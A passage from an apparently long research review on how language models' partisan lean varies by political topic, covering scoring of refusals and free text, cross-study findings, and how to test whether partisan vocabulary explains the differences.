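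A default lean is therefore best read as the lean a model shows to someone whose politics it doesn't know. If models adapt to the asker more on taxes than on abortion, a ranking of topics by lean could change with the asker. Repeating each question with different stated politics for the asker would show whether it does. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues similarly recommend measuring how far a stance moves as well as where it starts.

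### Refusals

Researchers can leave refusals out, count them as neutral, or report them separately. Törnberg and Schimmel left out the 5 to 7 percent of responses from which they couldn't extract an answer, and Chalkidis also excluded refusals. For Smartvote, Barmettler dropped models that refused more than a quarter of the questions and scored the other models' missing answers at the neutral midpoint.

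How refusals are scored matters little when they are rare, but they can be common on sensitive topics. Suppose a model refuses eight of ten questions on abortion and takes the Democratic side on the other two. It sides with the Democrats 100 percent of the time if refusals are left out, but 20 percent of the time if they count as neutral. Refusal also depends on the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of Barmettler's German referendum questions when given only the summary, but 13 percent when given the full booklet. A topic's refusal rate should therefore appear next to its lean.

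### Scoring free text

Somebody has to decide which side a free-text answer takes, and researchers now usually give this job to other language models. To check the judges, they measure how often the judges agree. Simple agreement is misleading when most answers are neutral, because two judges who labelled nearly everything neutral would agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

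κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Aldahoul and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral's Magistral label each answer to the real users' questions as conservative, liberal or neutral. The average kappa between pairs of judges was 0.38, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, if two judges each labeled 70 percent of answers neutral, 20 percent liberal and 10 percent conservative, they would agree on 54 percent by chance, and a kappa of 0.38 would mean they agreed on about 71 percent. In the study, all three judges agreed on only 52 to 64 percent of answers, depending on which model gave the answers.

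The researchers used the majority label, which removes some individual errors but not those that most of the judges share. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. If judges did this more on climate change than on crime, answers about climate change would appear to have a stronger lean even if the answers on both topics were equally balanced.

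Agreement can be much higher. Chalkidis used three judges from China, Europe and the United States and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and gives less weight to disagreements between neighbouring ratings. Alpha was 0.91 for answers to the templates and 0.82 for answers to the more natural questions, which were more hedged and so harder to rate. Judges are therefore probably least reliable on topics where the model hedges most. Human ratings of a sample from every topic would show whether the judges are right as well as consistent. Dutta and colleagues did a similar check by comparing GPT-4o's ratings of television news with those of research assistants.

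### The reference point

A model can look moderate or partisan depending on whom researchers compare it with. Aldahoul and colleagues found that most models fell between the two parties when they voted on bills from Congress, but all fell on the Democratic side when they answered a voter survey. The votes on bills may make the models look more moderate than they are, because a bill's description often doesn't make clear which side is conservative, and the models voted inconsistently.

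A model's lean can also be measured against the median voter, which, as with the estate tax, can give a different result from measuring it against the parties. Aldahoul and colleagues placed the median voter near 0.30 on a scale where the average strong Democrat is at 0 and the average strong Republican is at 1.

Comparing a model with party voters is difficult because the distance between the parties varies by topic. If a model supports a policy in 60 percent of its answers, and 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans support it, the model matches the Democrats exactly. If 90 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans support it, the same model is close to the midpoint between the parties. So on topics where the parties are close together, small errors in a model's score can look like a large partisan lean.

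### A worked example

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model six questions about taxation, each in ten wordings. On three of the questions, supporting the proposal is the Democratic position, and on the other three it is the Republican position. Each answer scores +1 if it takes the Democratic side, −1 if it takes the Republican side and 0 if it is neutral. Refusals also count as 0 at first.

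| Proposal | Party in favour | Democratic side | Neutral | Republican side | Refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the top income tax rate | Democrats | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Tax share buybacks more | Democrats | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Tax large fortunes every year | Democrats | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Cut the corporate tax rate | Republicans | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Repeal the estate tax | Republicans | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
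| Cut the capital gains tax | Republicans | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −0.2 |

The six scores average 0.37, a lean towards the Democrats. Their standard deviation is also 0.37, and dividing this by √6 gives a standard error of 0.15. With only six questions, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 2.57 standard errors either way, from −0.02 to 0.76. This interval just includes zero, so the data are compatible with no lean.

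If the researcher treated the 60 answers as independent, the interval would shrink to between 0.18 and 0.56 and the lean would seem certain, but this would be wrong because ten wordings of one question don't provide ten separate pieces of evidence about taxation. Leaving out the refusals would raise the score for the tax on large fortunes from 0.2 to 1.0, based on two answers. The average would rise to 0.50, and the interval would run from 0.04 to 0.96. If the researcher had asked only the three questions on which Democrats favour the proposal, the average would have been 0.57, compared with 0.17 for the other three.

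Comparing two topics is even less certain, because both scores contain error. If a second topic also had six questions with the same spread, its average would have to differ from taxation's by about 0.48 for the difference to be statistically significant.

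## Which topics show the strongest lean

Language models lean most clearly towards the Democrats on climate, gender, same-sex marriage, health care and government spending. Their lean is much less consistent on gun control, abortion and policing, where it changes with the model or how researchers ask. The evidence comes from essays, one-word survey answers, replayed conversations and readers' judgments, so a pattern that appears in several of these is unlikely to be an artifact of one testing method.

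### Essays and other texts on 212 issues

*IssueBench* covers the most issues. It took its issues and writing requests, such as for an essay or a blog post, from real conversations with chatbots, and removed anything that told the model which side to take. Ten models each received up to 1,000 of these requests per issue. Llama 3.1 70B sorted each text into one of five stances, from entirely in favour to entirely against, or marked it as a refusal. It often confused "entirely" with "mostly" but almost never mistook support for opposition.

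All ten models had a consistent stance on at least 70 percent of the issues. On 180 issues, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts, and on 111 of these the stance was for or against rather than neutral. Some of these 111 stances are not partisan, since few people would want a balanced essay on domestic violence. But Americans disagree about several of the five issues it wrote about most favourably: gender diversity, helping the homeless, environmental sustainability, the reduction of carbon emissions and gender-inclusive language. It was most reliably neutral on the two American parties, the ethics of abortion, the ethics of genetic engineering, and the effects of social media and AI on society.

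The models leaned less strongly on abortion than on carbon emissions, although abortion is at least as divisive, so a fierce dispute between the parties doesn't always produce a strong lean. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers phrased the issues, since "the ethics of abortion" names a debate while "the reduction of carbon emissions" names a goal. Phrasing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models consistently opposed capital punishment when the prompt mentioned "the ethics of the death penalty".

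For 20 of the issues, the researchers could compare the models with American voters who had answered a matching question on the website iSideWith. They scored the models on each issue from −1 (complete opposition) to +1 (complete support) by subtracting the share of texts against it from the share in favour, and scored each party's voters the same way. On 17 of the 20 issues, the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. Their average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. On legalizing same-sex marriage, for example, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.95, Democrats 0.96 and Republicans −0.24.

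On eight of the 20 issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party, mostly in a progressive direction. Democratic voters were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at −0.04, but the models scored about −0.5. The comparison is limited because visitors to iSideWith choose to take part and the 20 issues are just those that appeared in both sources. Still, it shows that models that lean Democratic don't always agree with Democratic voters.

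A strong lean also affects users who ask for the opposite view. The more often the models wrote purely positive texts about an issue by default, the less often they wrote purely negative ones when the prompt described it as bad (correlation −0.58). They usually still argued the requested side but tended to add a point for the other.

### Survey answers beside American voters

Aldahoul and colleagues also scored their models' one-word survey answers by topic. The questions came from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. Each topic has its own scale, on which the average strong Democrat scores 0 and the average strong Republican scores 1, so a negative score is further left than the average strong Democrat. The table gives medians and ranges calculated from the scores of the 39 models the researchers kept. It omits a miscellaneous category about executive orders.

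| Topic | Median voter | Median model | Range of models | Models left of the average strong Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.90 to 0.49 | 35 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −1.23 to 0.24 | 36 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.65 to 0.37 | 32 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | −0.46 to 1.92 | 2 |
| Policing | 0.43 | 0.12 | −0.63 to 1.45 | 16 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.23 | −0.69 to 1.94 | 17 |
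| Gun control | 0.33 | 0.36 | −0.28 to 1.13 | 4 |

The lean is strongest on health care and government spending, where the models also agree most with each other. On health care, 32 of the 39 models have the same score, presumably because they gave the same answers to the few questions on that topic. Nearly all the models are also on the Democratic side on climate, but the median voter is too, so the gap between them is small.

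On gun control, by contrast, the typical model is close to the median voter, and five models, including Grok 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, scored slightly to the right of the average strong Republican. The median model also matches the median voter on abortion, but few models are near that point. Seventeen are to the left of the average strong Democrat, and another 17 are to the right of the median voter.

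The wide range on abortion seems to contradict *IssueBench*, in which models wrote neutral texts about abortion and barely differed from each other. The survey's forced choice probably explains much of this discrepancy, and its small number of questions adds to it. In the 2024 survey, which combined guns with policing, GPT 5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.72, while the median voter scored 0.08. On the 2022 gun questions, both models and the median voter scored 0.33. The ranking of topics can therefore change considerably from one survey to the next.

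The parties are further apart on some topics than on others, so the table is better evidence of which party a model resembles on a topic than of how far apart its opinions are on two topics.

### The same topics in real conversations

Aldahoul and colleagues also looked for differences between topics when they gave real users' old ChatGPT prompts to five newer models. The three judging models labelled more answers liberal than conservative for every newer model. The difference ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast to 23.5 points for Mistral Large 3.

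The models leaned liberal most uniformly on criminal justice reform, racial equality, economic inequality and environmental policy. The older ChatGPT answers were usually neutral on the death penalty and free education, but most of the newer models gave liberal answers. These results agree with the essays on the death penalty and the environment, and with the survey on economic questions. They also suggest that "crime" is too broad a topic, because models can favour reforming the courts and still support the police.

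Grok leaned only slightly overall, but it had larger leans in both directions on individual topics. It gave more conservative answers than any other model (13.4 percent), though 20.4 percent of its answers were liberal. On war and the military, it was the only model with more conservative answers than liberal ones, by 5.7 points, and on surveillance and privacy the difference was 12.5 points. On criminal justice and economic systems, it was about as liberal as the most liberal models. The result on war is weak because it comes from 90 prompts, so 5.7 points is a difference of about five answers, and the judges often disagreed.

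The judges also labelled 59.4 percent of Grok's answers to prompts about alternative Nazi histories as conservative. This is weak evidence of partisan lean, because a story in which Germany wins the war doesn't express a Republican policy position.

Other findings about Grok also conflict. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites evaluations that place Grok among the left-leaning majority of models and another that found it was the only right-leaning model of eight. Both results could be correct for the questions used if Grok leans left on some topics and right on others.

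### What a pooled score leaves out

The 43-model study by Peng and colleagues separates highly polarized topics from less polarized ones, but it can't rank topics by lean. It combines the answers on four polarized topics (immigration, abortion, the presidential election and which party handles issues better) into one score:

score = (*D* − *R*) / *N* × (1 − *H* / log₂ 3)

Here *D* and *R* are the numbers of Democratic and Republican answers, and *N* is the total number of answers, including neutral ones. *H* is the entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they are spread across the three categories. It is 0 if every answer falls into one category and log₂ 3 (about 1.58) if each category gets a third. The score runs from −1 (always Republican) to +1 (always Democratic).

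The entropy term makes the score fall quickly when answers vary. For example, a model that gives seven Democratic answers, two neutral ones and one Republican one has a simple lean of 0.6. Its entropy is about 1.16, which reduces the score to 0.16. A low score can therefore come from a model that usually, but not always, gives Democratic answers.

Of the 43 models, 41 gave enough valid answers for a score. The average was 0.23, and scores ranged from −0.39 for Google's Gemma 2 27B to 1.00 for Claude 3 Sonnet and the Chinese model InternLM 2.5 20B. Twelve models scored below zero, and these were the largest group among the American models. The average shows a weaker Democratic lean than in the other studies, partly because of the entropy term and partly because the score includes abortion, on which models differ greatly. The models are also old, released between April 2023 and September 2024.

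On the less polarized topics, Peng and colleagues scored models on a scale from 1 to 5. The average model scored 3.15 for concern about climate change, 3.51 for concern about discrimination and 3.41 for support for intervention in foreign crises. These scores don't show which party's policies a model's answers favor.

### How readers judge the answers

In all the scores so far, researchers or other models decide which answers are partisan. A large survey experiment instead asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of answers from 24 models to prompts on 30 political topics, which produced 180,126 judgments. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. They judged one widely used model to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics. Readers may react to tone or to an omitted argument, so perceived lean is not the same as distance from a party's positions. Still, these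 results make it unlikely that the lean comes only from survey formats or from the models that act as judges.

When models in the experiment were also instructed to be neutral, readers found their answers less slanted, apparently because the answers contained more ambivalent language. On average, readers were also more interested in using the model again. Models were poor at predicting whether people would find another model's answer biased, which is a reason for caution about the replayed conversations, where all the judges were models.

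A 2026 *Washington Post* test made the lean look much larger. The newspaper reported that ChatGPT gave only the left-leaning argument in 80 percent of its answers and that Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43.3 percent. However, the instructions asked for simple language and limited answers to 30 words, which left little room for two sides. Some questions also paired a common view with one that few Republicans hold. One was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and a model can reject that idea without siding with the Democrats.

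A replication showed that the results depended heavily on the prompt instructions and the choice of questions. With the *Post*'s instructions, GPT-5.5 again gave only left-leaning arguments about 80 percent of the time. This fell to 62 percent without the word limit and to 34 percent without any of the instructions. It fell to 15.8 percent when the questions were also limited to those where at least 30 percent of each party's supporters favoured the answer attributed to their side. Under the same conditions, the figure for Claude Opus 4.8 was zero.

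An answer can present both sides and still favour one. On those final questions, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side, compared with 29.5 percent of Claude's. These figures come from other models' ratings, which the replication's author checked only in part. Still, they suggest that the lean is real, although the *Post* exaggerated how one-sided the answers were. The choice of questions can also distort a ranking of topics, because a topic will appear to have a strong lean if its questions offer a right-wing option that most conservatives reject.

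### Sweden, China and sixteen languages

A lean towards the Democrats doesn't necessarily mean a lean towards left-wing parties in other countries. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on Swedish writing tasks before Sweden's September 2026 election, covering 107 issues, including whether the state should take over schools and whether taxes should fall. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the researchers analysed just over 148,000 texts and compared their stances with the positions of the parliamentary parties. The models didn't favour any one party and were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT was mostly neutral. Grok deviated significantly from the others on migration, crime and gender, which one researcher linked to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model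 closer to his own views.

One explanation is that the political middle differs between countries. Output that favours a large role for the state in health care matches the Democratic position in the United States but is unremarkable in Sweden. European tests don't always produce scores near the middle, though. Barmettler found that leading models agreed most with left-wing parties on a Swiss questionnaire. Texts that present both sides may also have moved the Swedish scores towards the middle.

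A developer's country matters on a few topics. *IssueBench* found that models' stances were nearly identical on most issues. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the average difference between any two models was below 0.03. The two issues with the largest differences both concerned Chinese politics. The Chinese models, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China, while the others clearly opposed them. The Chinese models also mostly wrote positively about China's political system. On American issues, they leaned towards the Democrats about as much as the American models did.

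The language of the prompt can matter too. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For every topic, each model wrote passages for one side, passages against it and neutral passages. Another model then judged whether both sides had received equally good help in 12,318 pairs of opposing passages.

One judge rated 85.5 percent of the pairs even-handed. The rate was between 60 and 75 percent on gender, immigration and climate change, and above 82 percent on each of the other 11 topics. All 11 models did worse on those three topics. Two other judges gave different overall rates but agreed on which topics had the lowest rates.

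When the treatment was uneven, the "for" side got better help 11.5 times as often as the "against" side. On the three worst topics, the "for" side supported gender policies, migration flows and environmental policies, which in the United States would usually be the Democratic side. But Amayuelas and colleagues didn't assign the sides to parties, and on crime the "for" side supported security measures. Part of the imbalance may therefore come from a general tendency to give better help with arguing for something than against it, though that wouldn't explain why the problem is concentrated on three topics.

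The researchers also measured where each neutral passage fell between the same model's arguments for and against. Prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in this position as the choice of model did. Language mattered most on democracy and gender and least on renewable energy, and no language shifted the models in the same direction on every topic. Every model received the same translations, so an odd word choice in one language would have affected them all. 88 percent of the total variation was between prompts on the same topic, in the same language and to the same model, so readers can learn very little from one answer.

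### Which differences between topics recur

The table below combines these results. "Size" is a rough judgment, because the studies use different scales.

| Topic | Usual direction | Size | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and environment | Democratic | Large | High in essays, surveys and conversations |
| Gender and same-sex marriage | Democratic | Large | High, except for Grok in Sweden |
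| Health care | Democratic | Large | High between models, but mainly from one survey |
| Government spending and inequality | Democratic | Large | High in the survey and in conversations |
| Death penalty | Democratic | Larger than among Democratic voters | High in essays and conversations |
| Immigration | Mostly Democratic | None to large | Moderate; depends on model and question |
| Policing | Mixed | Small on average | Low; models differ widely |
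| Abortion | Mixed | None in essays, varied in surveys | Low; depends on model and format |
| Gun control | Slightly Democratic | Small | Low; changes with the questions |
| War and surveillance | Slightly Democratic, but Republican for Grok | Small | Unclear; one study with few prompts |
| Chinese politics | Not partisan | Large between developers | Chinese models differ from the rest |

The contrast between the environment and policing is among the best supported, and it also appears in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, which tested a different set of models. The leans on gender and same-sex marriage also recur, although the studies cover different issues under these headings, such as inclusive language, marriage and equality at work.

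Immigration is the hardest topic to place. In the survey used by Aldahoul and colleagues, 20 of the 39 models scored the same as the average strong Democrat, but 16 were to the right of the median voter. Amayuelas and colleagues found it to be one of the three least even-handed topics, while Chalkidis found almost no lean when a model was only providing information about it. These results are compatible if models can describe the dispute neutrally but write a better case for one side, or choose that side when they have to answer in one word. A single score for immigration would hide such differences, and a study that relates lean to vocabulary could reach different conclusions depending on which behaviour it measured.

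## Testing whether partisan vocabulary explains the differences between topics

If partisan vocabulary explains the differences between topics, models should show the strongest partisan lean on topics where the parties' words differ most. A direct test would score each topic on how much the parties' words differ and how strongly models lean, then check whether the two scores rise together. None of the studies below does this, but each measures part of it: which party's phrases models use, whether a model's stance matches its way of writing, or what a model learns from partisan text.

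### Which party's phrases models use

David Rozado compared the language of models with that of Congress in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, which the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published in January 2025. Rozado selected the 1,000 two-word phrases most characteristic of each party in congressional remarks from 2010 to 2022, and kept only phrases that were also fairly common in the *New York Times*. Twenty conversational models, six base models and two models trained on deliberately left-wing or right-wing text then wrote policy recommendations and comments on public figures.

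Rozado compared the phrases in these texts with each party's phrases using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of proportions differ. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets and *M* is their average, then

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The result is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the two sides share no phrases. A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means its language is closer to the Democrats'. In the earlier invented example, Democrats say "estate tax" 90 percent of the time and Republicans 40 percent. A model that says "estate tax" 80 percent of the time and "death tax" otherwise has a divergence of 0.01 from the Democrats and 0.12 from the Republicans, so its score is −0.11. The score would be the same whether the model argued for or against the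 tax.

All 20 conversational models were closer to the Democrats, and so were the base models, but by much less. The gap may come from post-training, but Rozado also points out that base models often write incoherently, which could hide an existing lean.

Rozado also cautions that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year" and "marine corps". If so, the whole comparison would be skewed, because a writer with no politics would look like a Democrat. The phrase score correlated at 0.80 with outside ratings of news outlets' bias, so it puts outlets in roughly the right order, but a correlation can't show which score is neutral.

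The two models trained to be partisan provide better evidence about how vocabulary relates to stance. Both mostly recommended the policies they were meant to favor. The left-wing model also used far more Democratic phrases, but the right-wing model used only slightly more Republican ones. A model can therefore take conservative positions without sounding much like a Republican member of Congress.

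Rozado did not test whether vocabulary explains differences between topics. The policy prompts covered 27 topics, but Rozado pooled all the phrase counts into one score per model. Each model wrote only 810 policy texts, compared with 4,350 comments on public figures. A pooled score depends on the mix of subjects, as Dutta and colleagues found in television news. ABC, CBS and NBC looked neutral partly because they spent about three quarters of their airtime on crime and miscellaneous subjects, the least partisan categories on every station. Rozado has published all the models' texts, so other researchers could calculate a score for each topic. But each model wrote only 30 texts per topic, so many of the 2,000 phrases would never appear.

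### Phrases that follow the conversation

A model may also pick up partisan phrases from the text it is answering. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) using partisan phrases from the 2021 record of Congress. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the same months a year earlier.

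Liberal-leaning users' comments moved 0.003 to the left after the release, relative to the earlier year, and conservative-leaning users' moved 0.003 to the right. Wang and colleagues also used a detector to identify replies that people had probably written with ChatGPT. Those replies shifted towards the politics of the post they answered more than human replies did, even when the user normally leaned the other way. If this is right, a model's partisan vocabulary depends on who it is responding to as well as on the topic, and a comparison between topics should use prompts that don't already contain one party's phrases.

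There are good reasons to doubt these results, however. The comments averaged only 34 words, and at least half scored exactly zero, presumably because they contained none of the phrases. Across all the comments, the phrase score shared less than 0.1 percent of its variance with each of seven machine-learning measures of political slant. The detector gave the median comment only a 16.5 percent chance of being human-written, but ChatGPT was available in just one of the four three-month periods, so the detector must have misclassified a great many human comments.

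The shift after ChatGPT's release may not be real either. Liberal-leaning users' scores moved by only 0.0001 in the year of the release. Nearly all of the 0.003 comes from the earlier year, when their scores moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues classified users by their comments from June to November 2021, which includes the first three months of that earlier year. Some users would have been unusually partisan in those months by chance and drifted back afterwards, which could produce the same pattern without any effect of ChatGPT. The researchers do say they found a change relative to the earlier year and not an absolute divergence, but they give no results by topic.

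### Separating what a model says from how it says it

Phrase counts can't show which side a text takes, so a test also needs a measure of stance. Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, measured stance and presentation separately in 11 open models, all of them now old. Each model wrote 1,000 headlines on each of ten policy topics, as well as headlines deliberately for or against a position, such as "pro same-sex marriage". The researchers converted all the headlines into numerical representations of their meaning and calculated whether the ordinary headlines were more similar to the "for" set or the "against" set. They used the difference between the two similarities, in percentage points, as the strength of the stance.

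Only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and topic were neutral. The models generally supported gun control, same-sex marriage, public education and health care reform. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 23 in favour of same-sex marriage and 7.4 in favour of reproductive rights, but 14 against immigration. On reproductive rights, five models were in favour, five were against and one was neutral, and the average strength was only 3.07. Abortion has one of the best-known pairs of rival terms, "pro-life" and "pro-choice", so such terms evidently don't guarantee that models will lean strongly or in the same direction.

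To study how models presented a topic, Bang and colleagues recorded which aspects of it the headlines covered, which people and institutions they named, and whether they described these positively or negatively. Models with the same stance on a topic often presented it differently. For example, both versions of Llama 2 supported same-sex marriage, but the larger one mentioned legalization in 32 percent of its headlines on the topic and the smaller one in 15 percent.

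None of these features measures partisan vocabulary. The method also doesn't fully separate stance from presentation, because a headline can resemble the "for" set without arguing for anything. The researchers treat "Same-Sex Marriage Now Legal in All 50 States" as support, though an opponent could have written the same headline as news. A model that writes about border controls because newspapers often do might also appear to oppose immigration. This may be why some of these models looked conservative on immigration when other studies mostly found a Democratic lean or no lean.

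### What a model learns from partisan text

If learning a party's way of writing also taught a model the party's positions, a model trained to write like each party's supporters should reproduce their positions. In *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies* (2023), He, Guo and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 chat model on 4.7 million tweets from liberals and 4.7 million from conservatives. They asked the model for a liberal or a conservative view on each topic, collected 1,000 responses, and compared the shares of positive, neutral and negative responses with those in real tweets from each side.

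The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's shares and the real ones for a selection of topics, before and after this training. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and grows as they become more different.

| Topic | Source of real tweets | Liberal side, before → after | Conservative side, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask mandates | Public | 0.16 → 0.03 | 0.10 → 0.01 |
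| Lockdowns | Public | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.12 → 0.01 |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Public | 0.06 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.12 |
| Bodily autonomy | Public | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.12 → 0.12 |
| Fetal personhood | Public | 0.33 → 0.39 | 0.09 → 0.55 |
| Abortion | Congress | 1.08 → 0.52 | 0.54 → 1.09 |
| Affordable Care Act | Congress | 0.04 → 0.22 | 0.18 → 0.06 |
| Immigration | Congress | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.18 |
| Guns | Congress | 0.06 → 0.50 | 0.06 → 0.33 |

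For both sides, the training improved the match on masks and worsened it on guns. The conservative match became much worse on fetal personhood, where conservatives have distinctive expressions such as "unborn child". The result on masks is surprising because the training tweets end on 10 April 2020, when the argument over mask mandates had barely begun. The model can't have learned much partisan language about masks from them. It may have applied general partisan attitudes to a new subject, or its mix of positive and negative responses may have matched by luck.

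The model learned the parties' tone better than their positions. On abortion, its conservative responses became much closer to those of Republican members of Congress in emotion (from 1.08 to 0.23) and in the moral values they appealed to (from 2.39 to 1.17), but moved further away in stance. The original chat model presumably didn't write like a Twitter user, so training on almost any tweets might have improved the tone, which weakens the evidence that style and position are separate. Some mismatch in stance was also likely because politicians wrote the tweets from Congress, and did so several years before the training tweets were written.

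On guns, the trained model correctly reproduced which party was more often positive, neutral and negative, although its shares of each were far from the real ones. He et al. did not measure how divided each topic's vocabulary was, so their figures can't show whether partisan training works better on topics with more partisan words.

### How to relate vocabulary to lean

To test this directly, a researcher would choose the topics before looking at any results. The vocabulary scores should use Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy's corrected measure and cover news and online writing as well as Congress, because models learn from all of these. The lean scores should average many questions on each topic, with equal numbers favouring each party. The researcher would then correlate the two scores, counting each topic once.

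The size of a lean should be analysed separately from its direction, because vocabulary partisanship has no direction. Its formula gives the same number if the two parties trade places, so it can predict how far a model leans on a topic but not towards which party. Suppose a model leans 0.8 towards the Democrats on one topic with a divided vocabulary, 0.8 towards the Republicans on another such topic, and not at all on two topics with a shared vocabulary. The size of the lean correlates strongly with vocabulary partisanship. But if Democratic leans count as positive and Republican leans as negative, the two leans cancel out and the correlation is about zero.

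Predicting the direction of a lean also requires measuring which party's terms are more common in ordinary writing. Rozado cautions that everyday English may contain more of the Democrats' phrases. If it does, the vocabulary explanation would predict mostly Democratic leans, which is what most studies of American topics find. This imbalance would make the phrase comparison a weaker measure of bias, but it would also support vocabulary as a cause of bias. Researchers couldn't confirm this from a list of congressional phrases alone, because many of the phrases have no rival term.

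Using the size of the lean also creates a statistical problem, because a size can't be negative and so random errors don't average out to zero. In the earlier invented example about taxation, the lean score had a standard error of 0.15. If the model had no lean on a topic with the same standard error, its measured lean would still have an average size of about 0.12. Topics with fewer questions tend to have larger errors, so their leans would seem stronger than they are. The researcher would need to correct for this or use a similar number of questions for every topic.

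### Other causes of a correlation

The gap between the parties' opinions is the most important confounder (a third factor that affects both scores). A wide gap encourages rival terms, but it also puts a model that usually sides with Democrats further from the Republicans, whatever words the parties use. In an invented example, a researcher scores a model on ten topics. The parties' supporters are 15 percentage points apart on five of them and 55 points apart on the other five.

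| Gap between the parties | Vocabulary partisanship of the five topics | Lean on the same five topics |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.52, 0.53, 0.54, 0.55, 0.56 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.0, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 55 points | 0.56, 0.57, 0.58, 0.59, 0.60 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 |

Across all ten topics, vocabulary and lean correlate at 0.76, but only because the topics in the second row have both a more divided vocabulary and a larger lean. Within each row, where the parties' disagreement is held constant, the correlation is exactly zero, so the overall correlation is not good evidence for the vocabulary explanation.

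A researcher can measure the opinion gap with surveys and control for it, but this could also remove some of the effect of vocabulary. Parties choose their words to persuade, so a divided vocabulary may have widened the opinion gap. The "death tax" survey suggests that the effect of wording on voters can be small, at least for a single phrase.

The amount of coverage can distort the comparison even if the researcher has corrected the vocabulary scores for small samples. Models are trained on more arguments about heavily covered topics, which could make their stances on them firmer or more balanced. Measuring how much of the training data covers each topic would help, but most developers don't publish their data.

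Post-training could hide a real relationship between partisan vocabulary and political lean. Suppose that word associations gave a base model a strong lean on abortion, and the developer then trained it to present both sides because the subject is sensitive. The finished model would show almost no lean on abortion, even though the two sides use different words to discuss it. That result would count against the vocabulary explanation, although vocabulary had caused the original lean. Comparing base models with their finished versions would reveal this, as long as the base models wrote coherently enough to score.

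Question wording is another confounder. If immigration questions mention "undocumented migrants" while trade questions use terms both parties share, a difference in lean between the topics may come from the wording of the questions. The researcher could use neutral terms where they exist and otherwise ask each question twice, once with each side's term. Averaging the two versions would give a fairer lean score, and the difference between them would show how strongly the model reacts to the wording. The vocabulary explanation predicts this reaction more directly than it predicts the lean itself.

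### The problem of few topics

Even a well-controlled study could easily miss a real relationship, because there are few topics to compare. A correlation *r* across *n* topics is statistically significant at the 5 percent level if its size exceeds

*t* / √(*n* − 2 + *t*²)

where *t* is the critical value of Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. For ten topics *t* is 2.31, so the correlation must exceed about 0.63. For 30 topics it must exceed about 0.36. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study with ten topics would find a significant result only about three times in ten, compared with about eight times in ten for a study with 30.

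Controlling for the four confounders above raises the threshold that the remaining correlation must exceed, to about 0.81 with ten topics and about 0.39 with 30. Errors in the scores make that threshold harder to reach, because they usually pull a measured correlation towards zero.

Testing more models doesn't solve the problem. Forty models and ten topics produce 400 lean scores, but the models resemble each other, and there are still only ten vocabulary scores. Splitting abortion into five narrower questions doesn't produce five independent topics either, since the same people use much the same words in all of them. But testing a wider range of topics is feasible. Yoo and Shin, in *Fair or Framed?*, analysed 10,850 news articles that seven models had written on 31 topics, and found a persistent left-leaning bias. Adding a vocabulary score for each of those topics would be a reasonable first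 test.

Until then, only a rough comparison is possible. Dutta and colleagues found that cable news was less partisan on health care and crime than on abortion, climate change and immigration. If television's slant reflected its vocabulary, the vocabulary explanation would fit models' strong lean on climate change and slight lean on policing. But models also lean strongly on health care and have no consistent lean on abortion. These two exceptions could have other causes, such as post-training on abortion or the small number of survey questions on health care. Crime would also fit less well if the vocabulary scores came from Congress.

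## Changing the wording while keeping the question

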